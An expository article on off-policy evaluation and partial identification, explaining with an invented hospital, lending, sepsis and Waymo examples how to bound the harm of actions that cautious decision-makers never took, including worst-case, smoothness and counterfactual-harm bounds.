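# Estimating the harm of actions that cautious demonstrators never took

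## Why careful records say little about danger

Hospitals, lenders and makers of automated vehicles record their decisions and what happened next. Statisticians and computer scientists use these records to estimate how a different way of deciding would turn out before anyone tries it on real people, which they call off-policy evaluation. Harm is the hardest outcome to estimate because people try to avoid it. Doctors withhold a risky drug from frail patients, and banks refuse applicants who look unlikely to repay. The more carefully they do this, the fewer bad outcomes their records contain, and the less anyone can learn from those records about how dangerous the avoided actions would have been.

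A *demonstrator* is the person or system whose decisions produced the *logged data*, a fixed record of situations, the actions taken in them and what followed. The *logging policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, by which the demonstrators chose their actions. The *target policy* is the rule whose harm an analyst wants to estimate, and it may call for actions that the logging policy never took. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that evaluating many different target policies requires a logging policy that sometimes takes every action, and that running such a policy can be unethical or ruinously expensive when some actions are dangerous.

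### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital treats 10,000 patients and gives some of them a high dose of a drug that occasionally causes serious injury. Its doctors sort the patients into three risk groups and record each patient's group.

| Risk group | Patients | Received the high dose | Injuries among those who received it | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
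| Medium | 3,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| High | 1,000 | 0 | – | unknown |
| All | 10,000 | 3,300 | 39 | 1.2% |

The target policy gives everyone the high dose. We want to estimate its *harm rate*, the probability that the dose leads to the injury in this population of 10,000.

A *potential outcome* is the result a particular patient would have under a particular action, whether or not anyone took that action. Every patient has one potential outcome with the high dose and another without it, and the record can contain only one of the two. The harm rate is the share of all 10,000 patients whose potential outcome under the high dose is an injury. The doctors chose the 3,300 patients who received that dose partly because an injury seemed unlikely, so the 39 injuries among them, about 1.2%, can't be taken as the harm rate for all 10,000.

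Low-risk patients make up 91% of those who received the dose but only 60% of the hospital. Part of the damage is easy to undo. If the 1% rate holds for all 6,000 low-risk patients, the dose would injure 60 of them, and if the 3% rate holds for all 3,000 medium-risk patients, it would injure 90. That makes 150 injuries before counting anybody in the high-risk group. So even if the dose turned out to be perfectly harmless to high-risk patients, which is not what the doctors believed, the harm rate would be 1.5%, already above the tempting answer. (This arithmetic assumes that within a risk group, the doctors' choice had nothing to do with how a patient would respond. That is a large assumption.)

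The same substitution happens when someone trains a predictive model on such records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained only on cases where a human decision allowed the outcome to be observed estimates the risk among the people the human selected, and that its users then treat this estimate as the risk for everyone.

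### Too few data and missing identification

Write h for the unknown injury rate among high-risk patients. The harm rate of the target policy is then

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × h.

The low-risk and medium-risk groups have *overlap*, meaning that the logging policy had a positive chance of taking every action the target policy might take there. (Epidemiologists call this positivity.) The high-risk patients form the *no-overlap region*, the situations in which the logging policy never took the action in question. Khan and colleagues split the value of any target policy into a part from the overlap region, which the logged data can determine, and a part from the no-overlap region, which the data cannot determine.

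The medium-risk term is estimated from only nine injuries among 300 patients, so the 3% rate is imprecise, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. This is a problem of *estimation*, and more records of the same kind would fix it. With a hundred times as many patients and the same doctors making the same choices, 30,000 medium-risk patients would have received the dose, and the interval would shrink to about 2.8% to 3.2%.

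Collecting data on a hundred times as many patients does not help estimate h, because none of the 100,000 high-risk patients would have received the dose. The doctors would behave identically in a world where the dose injures 3% of high-risk patients and a world where it injures 60%, so both worlds would produce the same records, however long the hospital kept them. This is a failure of *identification*. A quantity is *point-identified* if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its exact value. It is *partially identified* if they would only narrow it to a range, called the identification region. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves a general version of the two-worlds argument and concludes that more samples from the same policy do not solve the problem. Either someone has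 to take the missing action in the missing situations, at least occasionally, or the analyst has to assume something that links the unseen cases to the seen ones. Analysts who would rather not make such an assumption can use worst-case bounds, which let h be anything from 0 to 1.

An empty cell in a table does not show which of the two problems caused it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a small example in which all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took some action, leaving nobody to compare them with. Such people may be unable to go without the action, or each may have a 1% chance of going without it, in which case all 15 would still take it 86% of the time. Only a larger sample or outside knowledge can distinguish between these explanations. In the invented hospital, none of the 1,000 high-risk patients received a high dose. That makes a 1%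 chance of receiving one very implausible, but a chance of one in 10,000 would easily fit the record. The hospital example settles the matter by stipulating that the doctors have a firm rule.

Real hospitals have firm rules too. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, mentions that under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not receive clot-dissolving drugs. A no-overlap region can also consist of ordinary patients. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) describes patients who lose a lot of weight early in a treatment and have no side effects. Such patients are common, but practically none of them stops treatment at six months, so the records don't show what stopping then would do to them.

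### States, actions, rewards and value

The invented doctors decide once per patient, but most real demonstrators make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which they make the next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such sequences. A *state* is a description of the situation when a decision is made, an *action* is what the decision-maker does, and a *reward* is a number that scores what follows. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it over a whole episode, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The value of a single action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards.

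Reinforcement learning systems ordinarily try things out and learn from the results, but *offline* reinforcement learning doesn't allow this. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the term only for learning from a fixed dataset with no further data collection, because older names such as "batch" and "off-policy" learning sometimes cover methods that keep gathering data.

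In this scheme, the hospital example is a sequence of length one. The state is the risk group, and the reward is −1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, so the value of giving everyone the high dose is minus its harm rate. In the high-risk state, the value of the high dose is −h. The logged data don't narrow this value within the possible range of −1 to 0, but an algorithm that picks the best action in every state still has to use some number for it.

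### How caution removes evidence

Careful demonstrators limit the evidence about harm in several ways, which call for different remedies. In a situation that the record describes well, they may take an action only rarely, or they may never take it. They may also avoid an action for reasons that the record omits. When decisions come in sequence, they may begin a dangerous series of actions but abandon it before any harm occurs.

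An algorithm can favor a treatment because doctors rarely tried it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The algorithm received a reward only at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. The policies it learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There was almost no record of what happens to such patients without it, so the algorithm rated the barely tried option above options with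 known bad outcomes.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point, that maximising estimated value draws a policy toward treatments that the records cannot verify. Estimates err most where data are scarce, so a procedure that selects the highest estimate will often select an overestimate. Pessimism, the usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, assigns deliberately low estimates to actions with little data.

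Rarity is a much bigger problem when doctors make a sequence of decisions, because a patient's record is direct evidence about a target policy only if the doctors happened to follow that policy at every step. If they agreed with it 70% of the time at each of 13 decisions, independently, a full match would occur in about 1% of stays. When Gottesman and colleagues checked their learned policy against 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received the treatments it recommended throughout. Those 25 were also atypical, staying for under four decision periods on average, compared with 13 for patients in general. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice still matched only 167. Under one standard estimator, a policy of never treating anyone ranked above all the others, because the patients who received neither treatment had been in less danger to begin with.

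Lending shows what happens when demonstrators never take an action. A lender that follows a scorecard refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold, so nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain and once approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants whom the company had accepted in the normal way.

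That gap probably overstates the effect of the refusals. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had defaulted, the default rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would be only about 58%. The random sample must therefore differ from the rest in some other way, perhaps in when those people applied. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, though. An earlier analysis of the same lender shows how poorly accepted applicants represent all applicants. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) ranked a set of scoring models by their accuracy on accepted applicants and then on an unbiased sample, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. Lenders seldom have such a sample, because getting one means lending to people they would normally refuse.

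Withholding for unrecorded reasons is harder to spot because the table looks full. Suppose the 300 medium-risk patients in the invented hospital received the high dose because they looked sturdy to the doctor at the bedside, and nobody wrote that down. The medium-risk group has overlap and 300 outcomes to count, but the 3% is the injury rate of sturdy-looking patients. A hundred times as many records would make that figure more precise without giving the rate for medium-risk patients who looked less sturdy. This is *hidden confounding*, in which something outside the record influences both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome.

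Radiology may provide a real example of this problem. Radiologists often inject an iodine-based contrast dye to make blood vessels and organs visible on a scan. According to *Contrast-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a medical review, fear of damaging the kidneys is one of the most common reasons for not using the dye. *The Crucial Question About Contrast-Induced Nephropathy (CIN)* discusses a pooled analysis of 13 non-randomised studies with 25,950 patients, in which those who received the dye suffered no more kidney injury than those who did not. The dye may be harmless to the kidneys, or clinicians may have withheld it from the patients it would have hurt. *Iodinated contrast medium*, another review, reports that the result holds when researchers match patients who had the same estimated chance of receiving the dye. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers can estimate that chance only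 from the record, so they cannot account for worries that clinicians did not write down.

Research on influenza vaccines gives stronger evidence that such differences exist and remain after adjustment. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and adjusted for recorded differences. Nine still found a significant "effect" of the vaccine outside the influenza season, when there was almost no virus for it to work against.

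Recording more of the demonstrators' reasons gives the analyst more variables to adjust for. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that each added variable may remove some confounding, but it also divides the patients more finely and makes overlap harder to satisfy. If the invented doctors had noted sturdiness, the analyst might have discovered that no frail medium-risk patient ever received the dose. Recording sturdiness would then have removed the hidden confounding but created a second region with no overlap.

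A log can understate the danger of an action when someone intervenes before it causes harm. While Waymo was testing its automated cars around Phoenix, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and took over whenever a situation looked dangerous. The log includes the software's risky action but records the episode as ending safely, even if the car would have crashed without the takeover. This lowers the apparent harm rate. The recorded rate is the relevant one if the target policy always includes an operator, but it is too low for a car that will drive without one.

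*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates what would have happened if human operators had not taken over from the self-driving software. The researchers restarted the software in simulation from the moment of each takeover, with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings, and let it drive on for a few seconds. If the car's path then crossed that of another road user, a model of human braking and swerving simulated that person's reaction. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that had actually happened over 6.1 million miles with an operator and 65,000 without one. Five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, occurred only in simulation.

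Those 29 contacts are predictions based on a model that gives every driver a single fixed reaction to a given situation. Real drivers vary in how quickly they notice a car and brake. According to the paper, this variation can determine whether a simulated contact happens, and later models may change the outcomes.

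## Bounds that assume almost nothing

The Waymo researchers used a model to fill in unobserved outcomes. An analyst without a model they trust can leave those outcomes unknown and calculate the lowest and highest harm rates consistent with the record. The economist Charles Manski published such bounds for treatments in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), and economists now call them worst-case bounds.

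*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an earlier example of his that involved no treatment. A researcher wants to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later but can find only some of them again. The 6,700 patients in the invented hospital who did not receive the high dose are like the people the researcher could not find, because their outcomes under the dose could be anything.

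### Deriving the bounds

Split the 10,000 patients into those who received the high dose and those who did not. The harm rate of giving it to everyone is

(share who received it) × (their injury rate) + (share who did not) × (the injury rate they would have had with it).

The record supplies everything except the last rate, which we can call u. The first product is 39 injuries out of 10,000 patients, or 0.39%, and 67% of patients did not receive the dose. So the harm rate is

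0.39% + 67% × u.

Since u is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. If the dose would have injured none of the other 6,700 patients, the harm rate is 0.39%, and if it would have injured all of them, the harm rate is 67.39%. The width of this range, 67 percentage points, is the share of patients who did not receive the dose. The same is true of any yes-or-no harm, because the best and worst values of u always differ by 1. Manski (1992) gives the general rule in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*. If an outcome has a known minimum and maximum, the width is the distance between the two multiplied by the share of outcomes that are missing.

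A better calculation can't narrow the range, because a population with any value in it, including either end, could have produced exactly this record. Calculating bounds separately for each risk group doesn't narrow the overall range either. The bounds are 0.5% to 50.5% for the low-risk group, 0.3% to 90.3% for the medium-risk group and 0% to 100% for the high-risk group, and weighting these by group size gives 0.39% to 67.39% again.

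Comparing two actions is harder. Suppose that 134 of the 6,700 patients who did not receive the high dose suffered the same injury from some other cause. If nobody received the dose, the injury rate would be between 1.34% and 34.34%. Giving the dose to everyone rather than to nobody could therefore lower the injury rate by as much as 33.95 percentage points or raise it by as much as 66.05. Manski shows that worst-case bounds on such a difference always span 100 points, half the logically possible range, and always include zero. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from even an unlimited record of this kind whether the dose raises or lowers the injury rate.

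### Adding one assumption

Much of the 67-point width comes from possibilities that few doctors would take seriously. At the upper end, for example, the dose would have injured all 3,000 low-risk patients who did not receive it, although it injured only 1% of those who did. An analyst can exclude such cases by assuming no hidden confounding within risk groups, as the first calculation for this hospital did.

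The low-risk and medium-risk groups then contribute 1.5%, as before, and the only unknown is h, the injury rate in the high-risk tenth of the hospital. The harm rate is therefore between 1.5% and 11.5%.

Khan and colleagues use bounds of this form but assume the best and worst possible outcomes only in the no-overlap region. The width then depends on both the target policy and the record. If the target policy gave the dose to a random half of the high-risk patients, the width would be 5 points instead of 10, because the record contains outcomes for high-risk patients who did not get the dose.

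The new assumption removes 57 of the 67 points, but it can't be tested with the logged data. Whatever injury rate the recipients had, the other patients might have had the same rate if given the dose, so the record is always compatible with doctors who chose as if at random. Manski concludes that a researcher who believes the doctors chose this way can't be proved wrong by any data. But if the doctors gave the dose to the 300 medium-risk patients because those patients looked sturdy, the belief is wrong and the true harm rate could be well above 11.5%.

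### Losses without a ceiling

An injury either happens or doesn't, so u and h can't exceed 1. Suppose the hospital instead wants to know the average financial cost of the harm, and that cost has no known maximum. The average among high-risk patients could then be arbitrarily large, so the average for the whole hospital has no upper bound. This is true even if the no-overlap region contains only one patient in 10,000, because a large enough cost for that patient could raise the hospital's average to any figure. The lower bound is still informative if costs can't be negative.

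The analyst can pick a ceiling, but the upper bound then depends heavily on that choice. If a tenth of patients are in the no-overlap region, a ceiling of $1 million per patient adds $100,000 to the upper bound on the average, and a ceiling of $10 million adds $1 million.

Manski points out that percentiles are easier to bound than averages. Suppose the costs for low-risk and medium-risk patients are known, leaving ten unknown costs in every hundred. If all ten are higher than the rest, the median of the hundred is the 50th-lowest of the 90 known costs. If all ten are lower, it is the 40th-lowest. The median therefore lies roughly between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the known costs, however extreme the unknown ones are. But percentiles above the 90th, which matter most to anyone worried about disasters, have no upper bound, because the unknown costs could occupy the whole top tenth of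 the distribution.

### No injuries in 50 doses, and no doses

Suppose the doctors had chosen 50 high-risk patients at random, given them the high dose and seen no injuries. The probability of this result is (1 − h)^50. It falls below 5% once h exceeds 5.8%, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit for h. Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the limit after n patients and no events at about 3/n, here 6%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 99% confidence, the limit for 50 patients is 8.8%.

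With no doses, the probability of seeing no injuries is (1 − h)^0, which equals 1 for any injury rate h. Every injury rate therefore fits the record equally well, so there is no upper limit below 100%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators want companies to use the rule for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, but it can overstate the frequency of these effects rather than understate it.

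The 6% limit also depends on the random choice of patients. If the doctors had picked the 50 themselves, worst-case bounds for the high-risk group would still run from 0% to 95%, because 950 of its 1,000 outcomes would be missing. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report no burglaries with one where 10% report none and the rest don't answer. If the second city has a million residents, the rule of three puts its burglary rate below 0.003%, but this is correct only if the residents who didn't answer resemble those who did. The worst-case bounds are 0% to 1% for the first city and 0% to 90% for the second.

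Just fifty random doses without an injury would lower the upper limit on the hospital's harm rate from 11.5% to about 2.1%, ignoring sampling error in the other groups. The doctors in the example would presumably refuse to give them.

### Confidence intervals for bounds

The ends of the range are estimates, since the hospital's 10,000 patients are a sample of those it might treat. If the sizes of the risk groups are known, the 1.5% contributed by low-risk and medium-risk patients has a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points, and any error in it shifts both ends equally. A 95% confidence interval for the entire range from 1.5% to 11.5% has to extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from about 0.9% to 12.1%.

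*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) constructs a shorter interval, designed to contain the true harm rate but not necessarily the whole range of possible rates. The true rate can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If it is near 11.5%, the interval can realistically miss it only if its upper end is too low, so the full 5% allowance for error can go to that side. This requires a margin of only 1.645 standard errors. Nobody knows which end the true rate is near, so the analyst extends both ends by this margin and gets about 1.0% to 12.0%.

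The shortcut fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and the interval can miss it on either side. A supposed 95% interval may contain the true value only about 90% of the time. It would even be shorter than the ordinary interval for a point-identified quantity, as though missing data made the answer more precise. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier C that solves

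Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C equals 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.645 as the range widens. In the hospital, the range is more than 30 standard errors wide, so the correction is negligible. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that their general result relied on an unstated assumption about how precisely the width can be estimated, and he proposed alternatives. The assumption does hold for missing outcomes like the hospital's.

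With a hundred times as many patients, the interval would shrink to about 1.45% to 11.55%. It would never get narrower than 1.5% to 11.5%, however many patients were treated in the same way.

### Counterfactual harm

The harm rate counts everyone who is injured after receiving the dose, including people who would have been injured anyway. *Counterfactual harm* is the share of people whom the action makes worse off than they would otherwise have been. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about the result of an action, but whether hard braking prevented an accident is a counterfactual question, because it also concerns what would have happened to the same car if it had not braked hard.

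Even a perfect experiment can only bound counterfactual harm. Suppose a very large randomised trial finds an injury rate of 3% with the dose and 2% without it. Out of every 100 patients, the three injured with the dose might include the two who would have been injured without it, in which case counterfactual harm is 1%. Or all three might be patients who would otherwise have been fine, while the dose protects the two who would have been injured without it, in which case counterfactual harm is 3%. The trial would have the same results in both cases, because no patient is observed both with and without the dose. If p is the injury rate with the action and q the rate without it, counterfactual harm is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q.

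Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, trace these bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues and say they may be too wide to be informative. (Their "treatment harm rate" is counterfactual harm, which differs from the harm rate.) In an example from Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, half of users click when shown the old version of a website, and half click when shown a new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked from clicking and made everyone else click, so the share made worse off is anywhere from 0% to 50%.

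Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half of the trial's patients carry a genetic marker. Carriers have an injury rate of 6% with the dose and 0% without it, while the other patients have a rate of 0% with the dose and 4% without it. The averages are still 3% and 2%, but counterfactual harm is exactly 3%. If the marker instead separated patients with rates of 6% with the dose and 4% without it from patients who never suffer the injury, the range would remain 1% to 3%. Liang and Wu prove that finer grouping never widens the bounds, and that a well-chosen division into at most four groups makes them as narrow as the recorded characteristics allow.

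Some statisticians get a single number by assuming that, among patients with the same characteristics, whether a patient would be injured with the dose is independent of whether they would be injured without it. Applied to the whole trial, this gives 3% × 98%, or 2.94%. The assumption is odd for a frail patient, who might well be vulnerable with or without the dose.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) is part of a dispute about which kind of harm matters in medicine. It contrasts counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which occurs when some recognisable group of patients has more expected deaths with treatment than without. The distinction makes no difference for detecting harm from a randomised trial alone. Kallus's lower bound adds up the excess injuries in every group that does worse with the treatment, so it is above zero exactly when at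 least one such group exists.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply counterfactual harm to offline reinforcement learning. They compare each action with a reference action, such as a milder treatment, and define harm as the probability that a person in a given state has a worse outcome under the chosen action than under the reference. They also define a version that accounts for how much worse the outcome is. Their method estimates the probability of harm for every recorded decision and reduces the recorded outcome by a penalty proportional to that probability. A standard offline algorithm then learns a policy from the adjusted outcomes.

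To estimate the probability, Li and colleagues have to assume that there is no hidden confounding. They also need to know how closely a person's outcomes under the two actions go together, which no data of this kind can reveal. They supply this link with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one, and choose its correlation themselves. In the version with normally distributed outcomes, the probability of harm is

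Φ((mean under the reference action − mean under the chosen action) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes and shrinks as the correlation rises. The choice can matter a great deal. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the chosen action is better by 1 on average, the probability of harm is 24% with a correlation of 0, 16% with 0.5 and zero with 1. The same logged data would fit all three.

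Li and colleagues recommend trying several correlations, and do so using records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated harm of 0.268. At a medium penalty, the new method reduced this to between 0.081 and 0.113, depending on the correlation, but also lowered the average outcome by 13% to 16%. Their results table lists the unpenalised policy's harm as 0.268 at every correlation, although by their formula it should generally change, so the table doesn't reliably show how much the assumption matters. The method also needs outcomes for both actions. If high-risk patients never received the high dose, a model must extrapolate their mean outcome under that dose from other patients.

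### Whether wide bounds are useless

Kallus calls his own 0% to 50% range "very crude and uninformative", and a range of 0.39% to 67.39% looks worse. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) quotes a philosopher who says most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with". Doctors know a good deal about frail patients, and ignoring that knowledge seems perverse.

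Manski's reply is that bounds show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. He recommends posing several assumptions of varying credibility and working out what follows from each. The hospital's record gives these answers:

| Assumption | Harm rate of giving everyone the dose |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39% to 67.39% |
| No hidden confounding within risk groups | 1.5% to 11.5% |
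| The same, and high-risk patients respond like medium-risk patients | 1.8% |
| The patients who received the dose are typical of all patients | 1.2% |

Two analysts could report 1.8% and 1.2% from the same records, each with a narrow confidence interval, and more records would never settle their disagreement. Manski calls such conflicts "dueling certitudes". The table would show them that they disagree about which patients resemble each other, which a doctor could help them resolve.

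This is a good defence of reporting bounds, but not every range is useful for a decision. A hospital that tolerates a harm rate of at most 1% can reject the target policy on the second row alone, because the policy would exceed that limit even if the dose were harmless to high-risk patients. Approving a policy is much harder. The upper end can never be lower than the share of patients for whom the policy takes an untried action, so the bounds can show that a policy harms fewer than one patient in 10,000 only if it takes untried actions for fewer than one in 10,000. Worst-case bounds will therefore hardly ever justify approving a policy when the concern is a rare disaster. To lower the upper end without giving anyone the dose, the analyst has to assume something about h, for example that injury rates change only gradually as patients' recorded risk increases.

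## Bounds from smoothness, monotonicity and near misses

Few doctors would expect a drug that injures 1% of low-risk patients and 3% of medium-risk patients to injure 90% of high-risk ones, but worst-case bounds allow for this possibility. An analyst can use the doctors' expectation by assuming a limit on how fast the injury rate changes from one kind of patient to the next. The outcomes of treated patients then restrict how high or low the rate could be among untreated patients.

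Suppose the hospital gives its three groups risk scores of 1, 2 and 3, and its doctors agree that the injury rate under the high dose changes by at most 2 percentage points per step. Medium-risk patients have a rate of 3%, so h, the rate for high-risk patients, lies between 1% and 5%. The low-risk group is two steps away, and its rate implies only that h is at most 5%, so it doesn't narrow the range. With a limit of 5 percentage points per step, h could be from 0% to 8%.

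*Monotonicity* is the assumption that a rate moves in only one direction, here that the injury rate never falls as the risk score rises. The doctors don't have to agree on a number to use this assumption, but it gives only a lower bound. The injury rate for high-risk patients must be at least 3%, but it could be as high as 100%.

| Assumption about high-risk patients | Their injury rate | Harm rate of giving everyone the dose |
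|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.5% to 11.5% |
| Changes by at most 2 points per step | 1% to 5% | 1.6% to 2.0% |
| Changes by at most 5 points per step | 0% to 8% | 1.5% to 2.3% |
| Never falls as the score rises | 3% to 100% | 1.8% to 11.5% |
| Never falls, and changes by at most 5 points | 3% to 8% | 1.8% to 2.3% |

Every row also assumes no hidden confounding within risk groups, and the table ignores sampling error.

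Monotonicity would give a ceiling if the untreated patients were safer than the treated ones, but cautious demonstrators usually leave the riskier patients untreated. A hospital that tolerates a harm rate of up to 1.7% could still use the floor to reject the target policy, which it couldn't do using the first row.

### Smoothness with many characteristics

Real records describe people by many characteristics, so analysts need a version of the per-step limit that works in several dimensions. Khan and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition, which says that a function's values at two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points. If μ(x) is the average outcome of an action among people with characteristics x, and d(x₁, x₂) is the distance between two sets of characteristics, the condition is

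|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂).

The smoothness assumption applies to average outcomes, not individual ones, because two nearly identical patients can have opposite outcomes. Any large data set will contain such pairs.

Where there is overlap, Khan and colleagues weight each recorded outcome by the target policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the logging policy's probability. If the target policy would take an action twice as often as the demonstrators did, each recorded outcome of that action counts double. Where there is no overlap, this would mean dividing by zero, so they use bounds there instead.

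To get the bounds, they first fit a model that predicts average outcomes from the cases in which the demonstrators took the action. For a person i in the no-overlap region, they then look at every person j in the overlap region, take the model's prediction for j, and subtract L times the distance between i and j. The highest result is the lower bound for i:

max over j of [predicted outcome for j − L × d(i, j)].

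The upper bound is the lowest sum of the prediction and L times the distance. Each bound is multiplied by the target policy's probability of taking the action, averaged over everyone in the record, and added to the part from the overlap region. In the hospital, with L at 2 points per step, the lower bound for a high-risk patient is the larger of 3 − 2 and 1 − 4, and the upper bound is the smaller of 3 + 2 and 1 + 4, so the range is again 1% to 5%.

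This formula leaves out any restrictions that two people in the no-overlap region place on each other, and one might expect those to narrow the range further. Khan and colleagues prove that they don't. The distance from a treated patient to an untreated one is never longer than the route through a second untreated patient, so the direct comparison always gives a limit at least as tight. Without this result, an analyst would have to solve an optimisation problem whose computing time can grow with the fifth power of the number of records. With it, the time grows with the square. The bounds are also the best available under the assumption, in that unlimited data from the overlap region wouldn't narrow them any further. (The shortcut fails if the analyst assumes smoothness and monotonicity together, because untreated patients can then tighten the bounds on one another.)

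The price is slow learning. Worst-case bounds don't require a prediction of anyone's outcome, but smoothness bounds depend on predictions at particular points, often at the edge of the record. With d characteristics and n records, Khan and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimated bound shrinks at the rate

n^(−2/(d+2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no other method can guarantee a faster rate. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 2^(d+2) times as many records, which is 8 times as many with one characteristic and 1,024 times as many with eight. For worst-case bounds it takes four times as many, whatever the number of characteristics. The usual confidence intervals probably don't work at such a slow rate, and Khan and colleagues leave the construction of valid ones to future work.

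### Two experiments with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on data for which they could calculate the true value of the target policy. The first experiment used a standard yeast data set with 1,299 records in four classes and eight characteristics, each scaled from 0 to 1. An action was a guess at a record's class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The target policy picked a class at random according to the probabilities from a fitted model. The logging policy did the same but never picked a class with a probability below 5%, much like a demonstrator who avoids actions that are unlikely to succeed.

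The experimenters drew thousands of samples of different sizes and checked whether the fitted outcome model was smooth enough in the overlap region for each value of L. For L = 1, the model failed the check in about a fifth of samples of 1,000 records and in almost all samples of 2,000. For L = 2, it passed in every sample of 4,000 records but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. Large enough samples could therefore rule out both values, but no sample ruled out L = 3, 4 or 5. At 10,000 records, the bounds with L = 5 contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01, in 98.4% of samples, compared with 99.2% for worst-case bounds.

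Khan and colleagues conclude that the larger values of L are quite plausible, but those values are also very weak assumptions. With L = 5, two records that agree on seven characteristics and differ by 0.2 on the eighth can have expected outcomes of 0 and 1, so neither expected outcome constrains the other. L = 3 allows the same jump over a third of a characteristic's range. It isn't surprising that such weak assumptions did nearly as well as no assumption.

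Khan and colleagues used the same data to compare their method with an earlier one, proposed in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). After reducing each characteristic to high or low and setting L = 1, they found that the earlier method's intervals were mostly 40 to 50% wider than their own. Some of the extra width accounts for sampling error, because the earlier method starts from a confidence band around the model's predictions. The newer method uses the predictions themselves, so its intervals don't account for that error.

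The second experiment is closer to a real cautious record. For ten days in 2009, Yahoo showed visitors to its front page a featured article chosen at random and recorded whether they clicked. Khan and colleagues took 16,628 visits from a single hour and discarded some to imitate a more careful policy, which showed only the more promising articles to users who scored 0.5 or less on a characteristic associated with clicking. The remaining 10,086 visits were the logged data. The target policies lowered the cutoff to between 0.25 and 0.4, so some users would see articles that the imitation policy had never shown them. Between 4.3% of cases (at the highest of these cutoffs) and 16.8% (at the lowest) had no overlap.

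A model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated how well the target policies would do. The smoothness bounds widened as this error grew, because lower cutoffs put more users in the no-overlap region and further from the recorded users. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than worst-case bounds. At larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the random data.

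Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision and asking how smooth the outcome would have to be to justify it, rather than settling on one value of L in advance. In the Yahoo data, the policy with a cutoff of 0.3 is certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% only if L is at most 0.5. If the invented hospital tolerated a harm rate of 2%, it could approve the high dose for everyone only if h were at most 5%, which requires a limit of 2 points per step. The doctors can then debate whether 2 points is believable for their patients.

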